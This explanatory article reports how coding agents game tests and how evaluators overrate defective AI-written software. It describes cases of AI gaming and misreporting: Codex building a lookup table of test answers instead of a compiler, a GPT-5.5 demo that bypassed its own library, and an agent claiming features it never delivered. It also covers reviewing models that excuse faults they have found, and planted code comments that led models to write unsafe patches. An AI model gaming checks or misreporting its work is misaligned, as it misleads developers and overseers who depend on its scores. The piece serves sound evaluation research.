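# Specification gaming and evaluator overconfidence: why near-perfect scores can hide defects in AI-written software

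## What a score on AI-written software measures

Coding agents are language models that write, run and edit code over many steps with little human help. They often produce more code than anyone will read, so developers accept much of it based on a score, such as the share of tests the program passes. A high score doesn't guarantee that the software works. In *SpecBench*, a benchmark of 30 programming tasks, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's agent Codex build a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a machine can run. The version with the best score passed 97% of the tests that Codex could see, but it could not compile anything. Codex had run the test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and written code to look them up. The same version scored 0% on tests that Codex had never seen.

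The *specification* is what the software should do, including requirements that nobody wrote down as a test. A C compiler's specification covers every C program, and no test suite contains them all. The pass rate was a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the developers wanted. An *oracle* determines whether a program's behaviour is right. It can be a test with an expected output, a reference program that the new one must match, or a judge. The agent can see the results of *visible tests* while it works, but the evaluators keep *held-out tests* back for the final grading. An evaluation produces a *false pass* when it accepts defective work and a *false failure* when it rejects sound work.

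*Specification gaming* means satisfying the letter of a stated objective or check without achieving its purpose. *Reward hacking* is specification gaming that exploits the score developers use to train or select a system. The lookup table is clearly both, but most cases are harder to classify.

### How developers grade the software

Automated tests do most of the checking, because a machine can run them cheaply and get the same result each time. A unit test calls one small piece of a program, often a single function, and compares the result with an expected value. An end-to-end test starts the whole program and interacts with it from outside. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real issues from the code-hosting site GitHub, uses the projects' own tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues screened by people, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking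 the existing ones, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

End-to-end tests can come quite close to real use. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table written in one web framework, React, as a reusable library in another, Angular. Each of 222 browser tests compared a single observable behaviour of the new table with that of the original, which served as the oracle.

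When nobody can write down the expected answer in advance, developers use a *reviewing model*, a language model that grades work by reading or operating it. Anthropic's guide lists flexibility and scalability among the strengths of such graders, but their verdicts vary from run to run, and someone has to calibrate them against human graders. Their verdicts also depend heavily on what they are shown. In *WebUIProof* (2026), a benchmark for generated web interfaces, a reviewing model grades screenshots from 0 to 5. A blank page or an error page scores 0. Otherwise, up to two points go to visual design and up to two more to "interactivity", which at this stage means only that buttons, forms and similar components are visible. Because this doesn't show whether the components work, *WebUIProof* adds a second agent that carries out the interactions and measures how many succeed. *FronTalk* (2026),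 a benchmark of web development by conversation, argues for going beyond screenshots and source code because a screenshot records one visual state and reading the code can miss errors that appear only in real use.

*Interaction testing* means running the finished software and using its features, singly and in combination. A script can do some of this. For *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) collected designs for 18 applications and marked 8,487 controls by hand, noting what each should do. Their evaluator looks for each control in the running application and tries it. In an audit, 90.1% of the web applications delivered by 12 agent systems had at least one control that did not respond. The evaluator only approximates a human tester, though it does so fairly well. Human inspectors who compared screenshots from before and after each interaction agreed with its verdicts in 88% of cases.

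Human review is still the standard for checking the other methods, but it is slow and expensive. Reviewers who read the code will also find different faults from those who use the program. For example, an engineer at Anthropic had to click through a finished-looking game maker to discover that its games did not respond to input.

A grader also has to choose between scoring the agent's account of its work and scoring the state in which the agent left things. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a travel agent ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight, but the grader needs to know whether the reservation is in the database. Coding agents make similar claims. In one run that Ma and colleagues examined, the agent reported that it had finished a table with sorting, selection and resizing. It had delivered a single 1,758-line application file and no library, yet the work scored 221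 out of 222.

### Why defective work passes

A high score can hide a defect even when nobody cheats and no reviewer dismisses a warning, because the tests may not cover that defect. Zhao and colleagues also tested a genuine C compiler, 186,000 lines long, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. Its development had relied on the GCC torture suite, a widely used collection of more than 900 C programs, and the compiler passes the whole suite. But the suite only checks that correct programs produce correct output. When given incorrect C, such as a call with too many arguments or a variable declared twice in the same place, the new compiler silently accepts it, while the established compiler GCC reports an error. This omission accounts for almost all of the difference between the new compiler's 97.8% on tests of individual language features and its 83.3% on the held-out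 tests, 61 of which use invalid programs.

In other cases the reviewer sees the fault but excuses it. This is *leniency*, the tendency to accept work that the reviewer's own standard should reject. In early runs with Claude as the reviewer, the engineer at Anthropic watched it identify legitimate problems, then talk itself into dismissing them as minor and approving the work. More thorough inspection would not have changed those verdicts, because the reviewer had already logged the faults.

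An agent can also tailor its work to the check. The lookup table is a crude form of this, and Ma and colleagues found one that is harder to spot. A browser test cannot test a library on its own, so their tests ran against a small demo application that was supposed to use the library. In one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the demo passed all 222 tests using its own copies of the code for selecting, sorting and resizing, and never called the library's versions. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the library's resizing code with code that does nothing and reran the 29 resizing tests, which all still passed. When they did the same to a run in which the demo did use its library, 12 failed.

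The score does not distinguish between these causes, though each needs a different fix. Tests of invalid programs would have exposed the gap in the second compiler, but they would not help when a reviewer reads a failure and approves the work anyway, because there the problem is the reviewer's standard. The hardest case is an agent that builds towards whatever tests it can see, since it can build towards each new visible test too.

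### The arithmetic of a pass rate

Suppose that every program is either sound or defective. Let *p* be the true share of sound programs. Let *r* be the false-failure rate, the share of sound programs that the evaluation rejects, and *f* the false-pass rate, the share of defective programs that it accepts. Then:

reported pass rate = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The first term is the sound work that passes and the second is the defective work that passes, but a reader of the score sees only their sum.

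In a hypothetical set of 100 programs, 70 are sound and 30 are defective. A weak test passes all 70 sound programs and 28 of the defective ones. The score is 98%, but 29% of the programs that passed (28 of 98) are defective. A stronger test also passes the 70 sound programs, but only 4 of the defective ones. The score falls to 74%, and 5% of the programs that passed are defective.

| Test | Sound programs passed (of 70) | Defective programs passed (of 30) | Score | Defective share of passes |
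|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70 | 28 | 98% | 29% |
| Stronger | 70 | 4 | 74% | 5% |
| Stronger, but too rigid | 63 | 4 | 67% | 6% |

The same programs score 98% on the weak test and 74% on the stronger one, but a developer can be more confident in a program that passes the stronger test. About two in seven programs that pass the weak test are defective, compared with roughly one in eighteen that pass the stronger test.

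The bottom row adds false failures. If the stronger test is also so rigid that it rejects seven sound programs, the score drops to 67%, below the true share of 70%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that, on average, an imperfect judge overstates quality when *p* is below *f*/(*f* + *r*) and understates it when *p* is above. With a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-failure rate of 10%, that threshold is 75%, so the same judge would score a poor agent too high and a very good one too low.

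In the extreme case, a judge approves everything, so *f* is 1, *r* is 0, and the score is 100% whatever the true share of sound programs. The weak test in the example comes close to this, with a false-pass rate of 28 out of 30, or 93%. A batch with no sound programs would still score 93%, and raising the true share from 70% to 80% would lift the score by less than one percentage point. A team that watched only this score could mistake a large improvement or decline for noise.

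Anyone who knows *f* and *r* can run the formula backwards, as long as the two add up to less than 1:

*p* = (reported pass rate − *f*) / (1 − *r* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating prevalence from imperfect tests. Lee and colleagues apply it to reviewing models, and estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of work that both the model and human graders have judged. With the error rates of 30% and 10% above and a raw pass rate of 30%, about 200 calibration examples are enough to narrow the uncertainty interval to less than ten percentage points, provided the sample that the model alone grades is very large.

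Without a calibration set, nobody can work out the true fault rate from a score, even if the score looks perfect. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of reviewing models that check automated transaction agents, concludes that if a reviewer flags no faults, nobody can put any bound on the true fault rate without independent human data. *Evaluator overconfidence* is a verdict or score that conveys more certainty than the checks behind it can support. Its most common form is probably a score such as 98% reported without error rates.

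### When the score becomes the target

The correction depends on stable error rates. A false-pass rate from last month's calibration set is useful only if this month's defective programs have defects that are about as easy to detect. That is doubtful once agents, or the people who choose among their drafts, start optimizing for the score.

Goodhart's law describes this kind of problem. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later distinguished several ways this can happen. The popular wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on audit in British universities.

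Codex produced the fake compiler, a lookup table, inside a search procedure that kept many drafts and favored those with higher visible test scores. An earlier draft from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search discarded it in favor of the lookup table simply because the lookup table had a higher visible score. Whatever the visible tests' false-pass rate is for ordinary mistakes, it is close to 100% for a program built from the tests' own answers.

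People who build and study these evaluations disagree about the remedy. Some think strong automated tests are enough. They attribute the failures to thin coverage and to letting the agent see all the tests, and they think a large suite with a good held-out portion fixes both. Others rely on a reviewer, either a person or a model, that didn't write the code to catch what tests miss. A stricter view is that someone has to use the software, because many faults appear only when it runs and can't be found by reading code or looking at screenshots. The most pessimistic view is based on Goodhart's law, which holds that any measure degrades once it becomes a target, and applies this to the other groups' remedies as well.

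They disagree on three questions. The first is whether hidden defects are gaming or unfinished work. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between visible and held-out scores as reward hacking, though they grant that deliberate exploits are rare among the failures they inspected. Ma and colleagues reject the term even for the unused library, arguing that their tests set no false target and the agents never saw the tests' source code. The second is whether evaluations mostly pass bad work or reject good work. Nearly all the cases above are false passes, but Anthropic's guide describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which tests could assume a file location that the instructions never mentioned. An agent could therefore fail through no fault of its own. The third is whether stronger tests improve the software or only lower the score, as in the step from 98% to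 74%.

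## The view that strong automated tests are enough

An automated test's result depends on what the code does, not on how convincing it looks. Except for a minority of unstable tests, the result is also repeatable, so a change in the score reflects a change in the program. The reviewing model at Anthropic had discretion, and it excused real faults that it had found. A test has no such discretion, so one that expects 7 and gets 8 fails however well someone argues for the code.

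Tests can also be reused. Once someone has written a test for a fault found in a *patch*, a proposed change to existing code, the same test can check every later patch using only some machine time. A person reviewing patches by hand has to read each one again, even if it differs only slightly from the last, as Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*

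People who hold this view take a misleading score as a sign that the test suite needs improvement. They can point to *SpecBench*, where held-out tests exposed both Codex's fake compiler and the gap in the genuine one. They claim that better tests can bring the false-pass rate *f* in the pass-rate formula close to zero without too much effort or expense, and without raising the false-failure rate *r* very much. This is an empirical claim, and researchers have been trying to build such tests for about a decade.

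### Weak tests before coding agents

The problem is older than coding agents. Early program-repair tools generated many candidate patches for a bug and kept any that passed the project's tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches reported for three such tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Most of those patches did not produce the right outputs for the tests used to validate them, and were accepted because of errors in the evaluation scripts, which is a separate problem from weak tests. But the overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were also incorrect and amounted to deleting functionality, which a test suite cannot detect if it never uses the deleted feature.

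When DeepMind collected problems from the contest site Codeforces for AlphaCode, its system for programming competitions, it got only about 12 tests per problem because the site does not show long test cases in full. To see how much this mattered, the developers picked 50 problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved and read one accepted solution to each. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that 62% of those solutions were wrong. This figure is the defective share of passes, the last column of the table in the previous section, and not the false-pass rate *f*. The model had made a million attempts per problem, so even a rare kind of wrong program had many chances to pass the tests.

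They then made new test inputs by altering the existing ones, for example by changing a number by one or swapping characters. They kept a new input only if 30 solutions already known to be correct all gave the same output for it, and they dropped problems that still had too few tests. The average rose to about 204 tests per problem, and the share of accepted solutions that were wrong fell to 4%, a large improvement even though 4% of 50 is only two programs. But 46% of the accepted solutions still should have failed, counting those that were correct but too slow for the contest's limits.

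HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, was for some time the standard way to compare language models on code. It averaged 9.6 tests per task. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built EvalPlus, which raised the average to 764.1. For each task, ChatGPT was shown the reference solution and wrote about 30 starting inputs, then a script produced up to a thousand more by altering them according to their type. Each model-written solution had to match the reference solution's output on every input.

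One of the benchmark's tasks asks for the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. The original tests missed the error because their inputs happened to come out in the right order. Across the benchmark, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% under the new tests, so about 20 of the 145 programs that had passed the old tests were wrong. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, an open model, had tied with ChatGPT at 73.2% on the old tests but led by 64.6% to 63.4% on the new ones. That lead amounts to two tasks, so it is better evidence that the old ranking was fragile than that WizardCoder-CodeLlama is the better model.

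### How to strengthen a suite

HumanEval's functions are a few lines long and are easy to test on a thousand inputs. SWE-bench's tests are harder to strengthen, because each task is an issue in a large existing project and the agent has to submit a patch. Each issue comes with a *reference patch*, the fix the project's developers adopted. The agents do not see the grading tests, so when a wrong patch passes, thin test coverage is a more natural explanation than an agent tailoring its patch to the tests.

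#### Run the tests that already exist

The easiest step is to run all the tests a project already has. SWE-bench grades a patch by running only the test files that the developers changed while fixing that issue, so a patch that fixes the issue but breaks something elsewhere can pass. Wang and colleagues took 877 accepted patches from three tools, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, and ran every test file in each project. They excluded tests that only checked coding style. When a test exposed a difference, they repeated it 20 times on the reference patch to weed out unstable tests. On average, 7.8% of the accepted patches turned out to be wrong, and the tools' scores fell by 4.5 percentage points. In one case, a patch for the web framework Django was supposed to encode session data in an older format under a certain setting. It passed the usual tests but failed another developer test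 because the existing decoding function could not read its output.

#### Compare the patch with the reference

Developers' tests still leave gaps, so the next step is *differential testing*, which looks for inputs on which the submitted patch and the reference patch behave differently. EvalPlus used a simple form of it. For whole projects, Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff. It first finds functions where a difference could show, which are those that the project's tests call directly and that contain or call code altered by the patch. It then gives a language model both patches and the relevant code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff keeps the test only if it passes in all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

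For example, PatchDiff exposed a defect in CodeStory's patch for an issue in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With a certain option switched off, SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when creating a point, even if the coordinates were real numbers. The reference patch corrected the check, while CodeStory's patch skipped it whenever the option was off and still passed the tests. PatchDiff then produced a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate. CodeStory's patch wrongly accepts this point, which the reference patch rejects.

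PatchDiff found a difference in 29.6% of the accepted patches, but not all of these are wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of them by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not say what should happen. In one such issue, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a figure object to a file. With CodeStory's patch, the reloaded figure had no drawing surface, while the reference patch kept the surface accessible.

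Wang and colleagues estimate from the clear cases that 11% of all accepted patches are wrong and that this inflates scores by a little over six points. Rejecting every patch that differs from its reference would have lowered scores by 17.3 points. Between 29% and 95% of the differing patches in the sample are wrong, depending on how one judges the 51 undecided patches. More testing cannot narrow that range, because the tests have already established what the patches do.

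#### Test the code that no test runs

*Coverage* is the share of a program's lines or branches that a test suite runs. Standard tools can list the lines that no test reaches, and a person or a language model can then write tests for them. This catches faults in code that the suite had never run. But a test may run a line without usefully checking the result, so a suite can run every line of a faulty program without detecting the fault.

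Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more. One test checks that a 30-euro order has a delivery charge, and another checks that an 80-euro order has none. Together they run both branches of the code, so coverage is complete. If a programmer had written "more than 50" instead of "50 or more", both tests would still pass, but a customer who spent exactly 50 euros would pay for delivery.

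#### Plant faults and count how many the tests catch

*Mutation testing* measures this weakness directly, and dates from the 1970s. A tool makes many copies of a correct program and plants one small fault in each, such as changing "50 or more" to "more than 50". Each faulty copy is a *mutant*. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the suite has *killed* it, and otherwise the mutant has survived. The usual summary is

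mutation score = mutants killed / (mutants planted − equivalent mutants)

An *equivalent mutant* behaves the same as the original program, so no test can kill it. Equivalent mutants are hard to recognise because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Any other surviving mutant shows which test to write. In the shop example, that test would place an order for exactly 50 euros.

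Ma and colleagues used a crude version of this when they disabled the Angular library's resizing code and reran the tests.

Liu and colleagues compared these criteria directly, which is rare. To shrink their HumanEval suite, they kept, in separate trials, just enough of the added tests to preserve the full suite's branch coverage, to kill the same mutants, or to catch the same wrong programs written by other language models. GPT-4's score on each selection shows how many of its wrong programs those tests still caught.

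| Tests used | Average tests per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Plus tests that preserve coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Plus tests that kill the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Plus tests that catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Full enlarged suite | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Fourteen well-chosen tests caught most of the wrong programs that 764 tests caught. For GPT-4, choosing tests by code coverage worked least well and choosing them by mutation testing was clearly better, although the two were about equal for several smaller models. For every model, the best method was to choose tests that caught wrong programs written by other models, presumably because models tend to make the same mistakes. This is encouraging for the view that strong tests are enough, since each wrong program found makes the suite better at catching others.

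### Generated tests for SWE-bench

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, used a language model to write new tests for SWE-bench projects. The model narrowed down where each test belonged, from files to functions to lines, and then wrote it. The tool ran each new test on both the reference patch and the submitted patch. If the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case to decide whether the original tests had been inadequate. In one issue, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing values. The original test had missing values in both the x and the y data. A new test had one only in x, and an IBM agent's patch that had passed the original test stopped with an error.

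The researchers found inadequate tests for 23 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset, and for 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Of the patches accepted on those issues, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong in Lite and 92 of 584 (15.7%) in Verified. These percentages cover only the issues found to have inadequate tests, so the error rate over a whole benchmark would be much lower. The effect on the leading scores was also modest, with the top two agents on SWE-bench Verified both dropping to 53.6%, from 55.0% and 54.2%.

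Part of that correction came from fixing a script rather than from adding tests. SWE-bench uses the script to read the names and results of tests from a log, and it made errors when an entry ran over two lines. The fix changed the recorded test data for more than half the issues in each subset and exposed 79 more patches in SWE-bench Verified that should not have passed. Part of the problem was in the code around the tests, as it was with the repair tools that Qi and colleagues examined.

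A year later, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study again with Boxi Yu as first author, found far more. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the tests in a two-stage process that combines most of the steps above.

The first stage adds tests for code that the existing tests miss. GPT-5 receives the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and writes a broader set of tests. It then checks its own tests for any that are too closely tied to the reference patch. For an issue in the astronomy library Astropy, the reference patch had reworded an error message about missing columns, and GPT-5's first test required one exact sentence. The revised test only checks that the message contains a few key words and the column names. Next, *program slicing* traces which lines affect the changed code and which lines it affects, within the same function or class. A coverage tool identifies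 which of these lines still lack a test, and GPT-5 writes tests for them.

The second stage is a form of mutation testing in which the planted faults are whole patches rather than single altered symbols. GPT-5 writes patches that are subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. Another Astropy issue concerned a file format that marks missing values with the word "NO" in any capitalisation. The reference patch accepts every form. GPT-5's mutant accepts "NO" and "no", the only two forms in the existing tests, but fails on "No".

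Three language models then vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. On a sample of 100 mutants, this procedure agreed with human annotators on equivalence 98% of the time. If a wrong mutant passes the first stage's tests, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If an equivalent mutant fails them, the tests are too strict, and GPT-5 loosens them.

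Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 agents that led SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and at least one patch failed on 251 of the 500 issues. The average score fell by 14.6 percentage points. The leading agent, TRAE with ByteDance's model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro took the lead at 65.4%. Writing the tests cost about $2.50 per issue.

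All 30 agents changed rank, but they had started within 8.4 points of each other, so modest differences in how many patches they lost were enough to reorder them. The same researchers also regraded 29 models that used only a command line and whose original scores ranged from 8% to 74.4%. Seventeen of those kept their rank, and none moved by more than three places. Weak tests seem to have made the order of closely matched systems unreliable without hiding large differences between systems.

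GPT-5's first batch of tests, before any work on coverage or mutants, caught wrong patches on 190 issues and lowered the average score by 10.3 points. The coverage step raised these totals to 198 issues and 11.3 points, and the mutants raised them to 251 issues and 14.6 points. Most of the drop in score therefore came from a capable model, given the issue and the reference patch, simply trying to write thorough tests. The mutants added considerably more than coverage did, which fits the pattern for GPT-4 on HumanEval.

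SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark, but its tests were no better. It requires larger changes in several programming languages, and the best agent scored 45.9% on it. On a sample of 150 of its issues, the same process lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points.

### What a stronger suite can get wrong

All these methods judge correctness by the reference solution, so a generated test can require an arbitrary detail of it. The testing tool pytest used to crash when displaying a certain kind of binary data. The reference patch fixed this with a function that also shortens the displayed text, and the patch set the limit at 42 characters. The issue doesn't mention a limit, and the function's default is 240. But GPT-5 wrote a test that fails any patch whose output is longer than 42 characters, which would reject correct fixes.

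This happened despite two separate steps meant to prevent it. When Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 issues by hand, they found the same kind of problem in 53 and corrected those tests before calculating the results above. Leaving out the 53 issues gives a more cautious figure of 1,683 rejected patches, about 15% of the total, and an average drop of 11.2 points. The main finding still holds, but confirming it required inspecting the entire benchmark by hand. Anyone who ran the process without that inspection would have graded about a tenth of the issues with faulty tests.

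The remaining rejections may not all be deserved. Yu and colleagues call these patches semantically incorrect. When they sorted 100 of them by cause, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes, but they had no category for sound patches that the new tests had wrongly rejected. Wang and colleagues, who did allow for doubt, could not reach a verdict on two thirds of the patches they inspected. The two samples are not strictly comparable, because PatchDiff flags any difference, while *SWE-ABS* is designed to filter out irrelevant ones. Still, the contrast is large enough that the 19.8% probably includes some judgement calls.

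The example that opens the *SWE-ABS* paper is arguably one of them. The task, from a Django issue, is to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five accepted patches do not, and they fail a new test that supplies the password as a number. A careful programmer would include the conversion, but the paper's summary of the issue does not mention passwords that are not text. Whether the issue implicitly requires support for them depends on what Django's maintainers wanted.

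Defenders of testing reasonably reply that the fault lies in the specification. If nobody has said what should happen, no grader can mark the result fairly, and writing a test at least forces someone to decide. Liu and colleagues did this on a small scale by defining the legitimate inputs for 83 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, for instance only positive numbers, so that no program would fail on an input the task had never defined. Wang and colleagues likewise call for benchmarks with better-specified issues. This answer is convincing for short functions, but for a large application, someone would have to write down every requirement in advance, including the many that people don't think to mention.

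The reference solution can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One of them checks whether a date is valid, but a missing pair of brackets made the rule for 30-day months apply to every month, so it rejected 31 December 1999. None of the original tests caught this. If the researchers had compared programs with that solution on thousands of new inputs, they would have marked correct programs as wrong. They rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them.

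Much new software is built from a written description, with no reference to reproduce, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not apply in that case. Someone has to work out the expected results from the description, and the suite will be only as good as that person's reading of it. Although a finished test is applied mechanically, every suite discussed here also depends, to a lesser degree, on fallible people or models to decide what the tests require. Two researchers ruled on the doubtful cases in *UTBoost*, and three language models voted on the mutants in *SWE-ABS*.

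Finally, a test suite checks only a sample of a program's behaviour. If the inputs were drawn at random from the ways people will use the program, and nobody had chosen the program for its score on them, passing all *n* tests would imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3/*n*. For 764 tests, that is 0.4% of uses. Test writers instead pick inputs they expect to cause trouble, which finds more faults per test but gives no such guarantee about the faults that remain.

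The SWE-bench results also do not show that undetected faults are running out. *SWE-ABS* examined 11,041 accepted patches, which had passed every test that SWE-bench ran on them. *UTBoost*'s tests rejected 105 of these patches, and the new *SWE-ABS* suite rejected about twenty times as many. The *UTBoost* count was therefore far below the number of wrong patches, and nobody has yet shown that the *SWE-ABS* count is close to the true total.

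## The view that a separate reviewer can catch what tests miss

Tests check only the requirements that someone has written tests for. A person who orders a music program wants tracks that are easy to arrange, screens that make sense, and no important features missing, but few of those wishes become tests. A reviewer can start from the request itself, notice a missing feature that no test covers, and judge whether the design is good.

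People who hold this view add that the reviewer should not be the author. An agent that misread the request while writing the program will probably misread it the same way while checking. A separate reviewer that starts from the request may read it correctly, and developers can make it more critical without making the author too cautious. Human teams have long had someone other than the author review code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that more participation in code review is associated with fewer defects after release.

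### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

The best-known attempt to build such a reviewer comes from Rajasekaran, the engineer at Anthropic whose game maker looked finished but did not respond to input. Rajasekaran began with web design, where no test can measure whether a page looks generic, and gave two agents four criteria: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. A generator built a page. An evaluator, calibrated on example scores, opened the page in a browser, explored it and wrote a critique. The generator then revised its work, and the cycle repeated for 5 to 15 rounds. In a run for a fictional Dutch art museum, the generator discarded a tidy landing page after nine rounds and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms. Scores generally rose before levelling off, although Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

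For whole applications, Rajasekaran used three agents, all running Claude Opus 4.5. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It was instructed to avoid technical detail, because a mistake there would carry over into everything built by a second agent, the generator. The generator built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.

Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on what would count as finished. The agreement for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria, all for the game maker's level editor. This partly answers the complaint that testing requires someone to write down every requirement in advance, because the models wrote the requirements themselves, one feature at a time.

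After the sprint, the evaluator operated the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a browser, and checked the interface, the server and the database. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The sprint failed if any grade fell below its minimum, so an attractive interface could not make up for a broken feature. The generator then received a list of faults to fix.

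Rajasekaran used the same one-sentence prompt to ask a single agent and the full system for a tool to make retro 2D games. The single agent's version had the expected editors, but the link between the character definitions and the running game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where. The full system planned 16 features over ten sprints and produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although the character overlapped a platform after landing on it and one level had a wall too high to jump. The full system cost more than 20 times as much.

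The comparison used only one run of each setup, and the person who designed the system judged the results. The two runs also differed in planning, agreed criteria, review and budget. A single agent with 20 times the budget might have repaired the game too. The logs are better evidence of the evaluator's contribution, because they record specific faults it reported against the agreed criteria.

A later run shows more clearly what a reviewer can add. Rajasekaran asked a simplified system running the newer Claude Opus 4.6 to build a digital audio workstation, a program for recording and mixing music. The generator now worked without sprints, and the evaluator reviewed the whole build at the end. The run took about four hours and cost $124. In its first review, the evaluator praised the design but reported that several core features were only for display. Users could not drag clips along the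 timeline, and the instruments had no control panels. The next review found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The evaluator could not judge the music because Claude cannot hear.

Rajasekaran also found the evaluator less useful with the newer model, Opus 4.6. It was unnecessary overhead on tasks the model could do reliably by itself, though it still helped on parts at the edge of the model's ability. Developers therefore have to reconsider with each new model whether review is worthwhile. That decision is awkward because a developer who has stopped reviewing has fewer ways to find out that a task was harder than it looked.

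### Why the author makes a poor reviewer

Agents that Rajasekaran asked to assess their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person would have found it mediocre. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in ten models. In the part on correctness, a model wrote a patch for a SWE-bench issue and then rated how likely the patch was to be right. The researchers asked for the rating either in the conversation where the model had just written the patch or in a new one, where they presented the patch as a proposal from an unnamed source.

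The researchers measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the benchmark's tests from patches that failed, using the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. That chance was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in a follow-up message, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for wrong patches. In a related security experiment, the researchers planted comments in the code that led models to write unsafe patches. In one setting, a model reviewing its own unsafe patch in the same conversation was five times as likely to approve it.

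Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, and neither did giving it more room to reason. The bias depended on whether the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, so a developer can remedy it just by pasting the patch into a new conversation. But the bias was much weaker when models rated patches from other sources, so a developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed collection of other people's patches may miss it.

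Starting a new conversation with the same model does not change its training. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. One small Llama model underrated its own output.

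Self-preference is hard to measure, because a strong model ought to prefer its own answers to those of a weak one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model whose answers were always better would look completely biased under the simpler methods. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with a trusted outside judgement of the same answers. Self-preference may also extend beyond formal model families, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work in which judges favoured models that behaved like themselves. Choosing a reviewer from a different developer is a reasonable precaution, but a difference in average scores does not show how many more defects that reviewer would catch.

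### Leniency after separation

Even with the two roles separated, Rajasekaran's evaluator was lenient, because it was still a language model and tended to rate other models' output generously. In early runs, it found faults and then dismissed them, and it tested superficially instead of trying unusual cases. Rajasekaran read its logs, found verdicts that a careful person would have disagreed with, rewrote its instructions and ran it again.

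After several rounds of tuning, the evaluator's verdicts seemed reasonable, and Rajasekaran concluded that making a separate evaluator sceptical is far easier than making a generator critical of its own work. The tuned evaluator still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features. Rajasekaran did not publish its error rates, so nobody can apply the pass-rate formula to this evaluator.

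Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured error rates for 14 models that had not been tuned to be strict. The models judged feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Feedback was invalid if it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that was not there. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. In the pass-rate formula, their false-failure rate *r* was therefore under 4% and their false-pass rate *f* was over 75%. Jain and colleagues call this pattern *agreeableness*.

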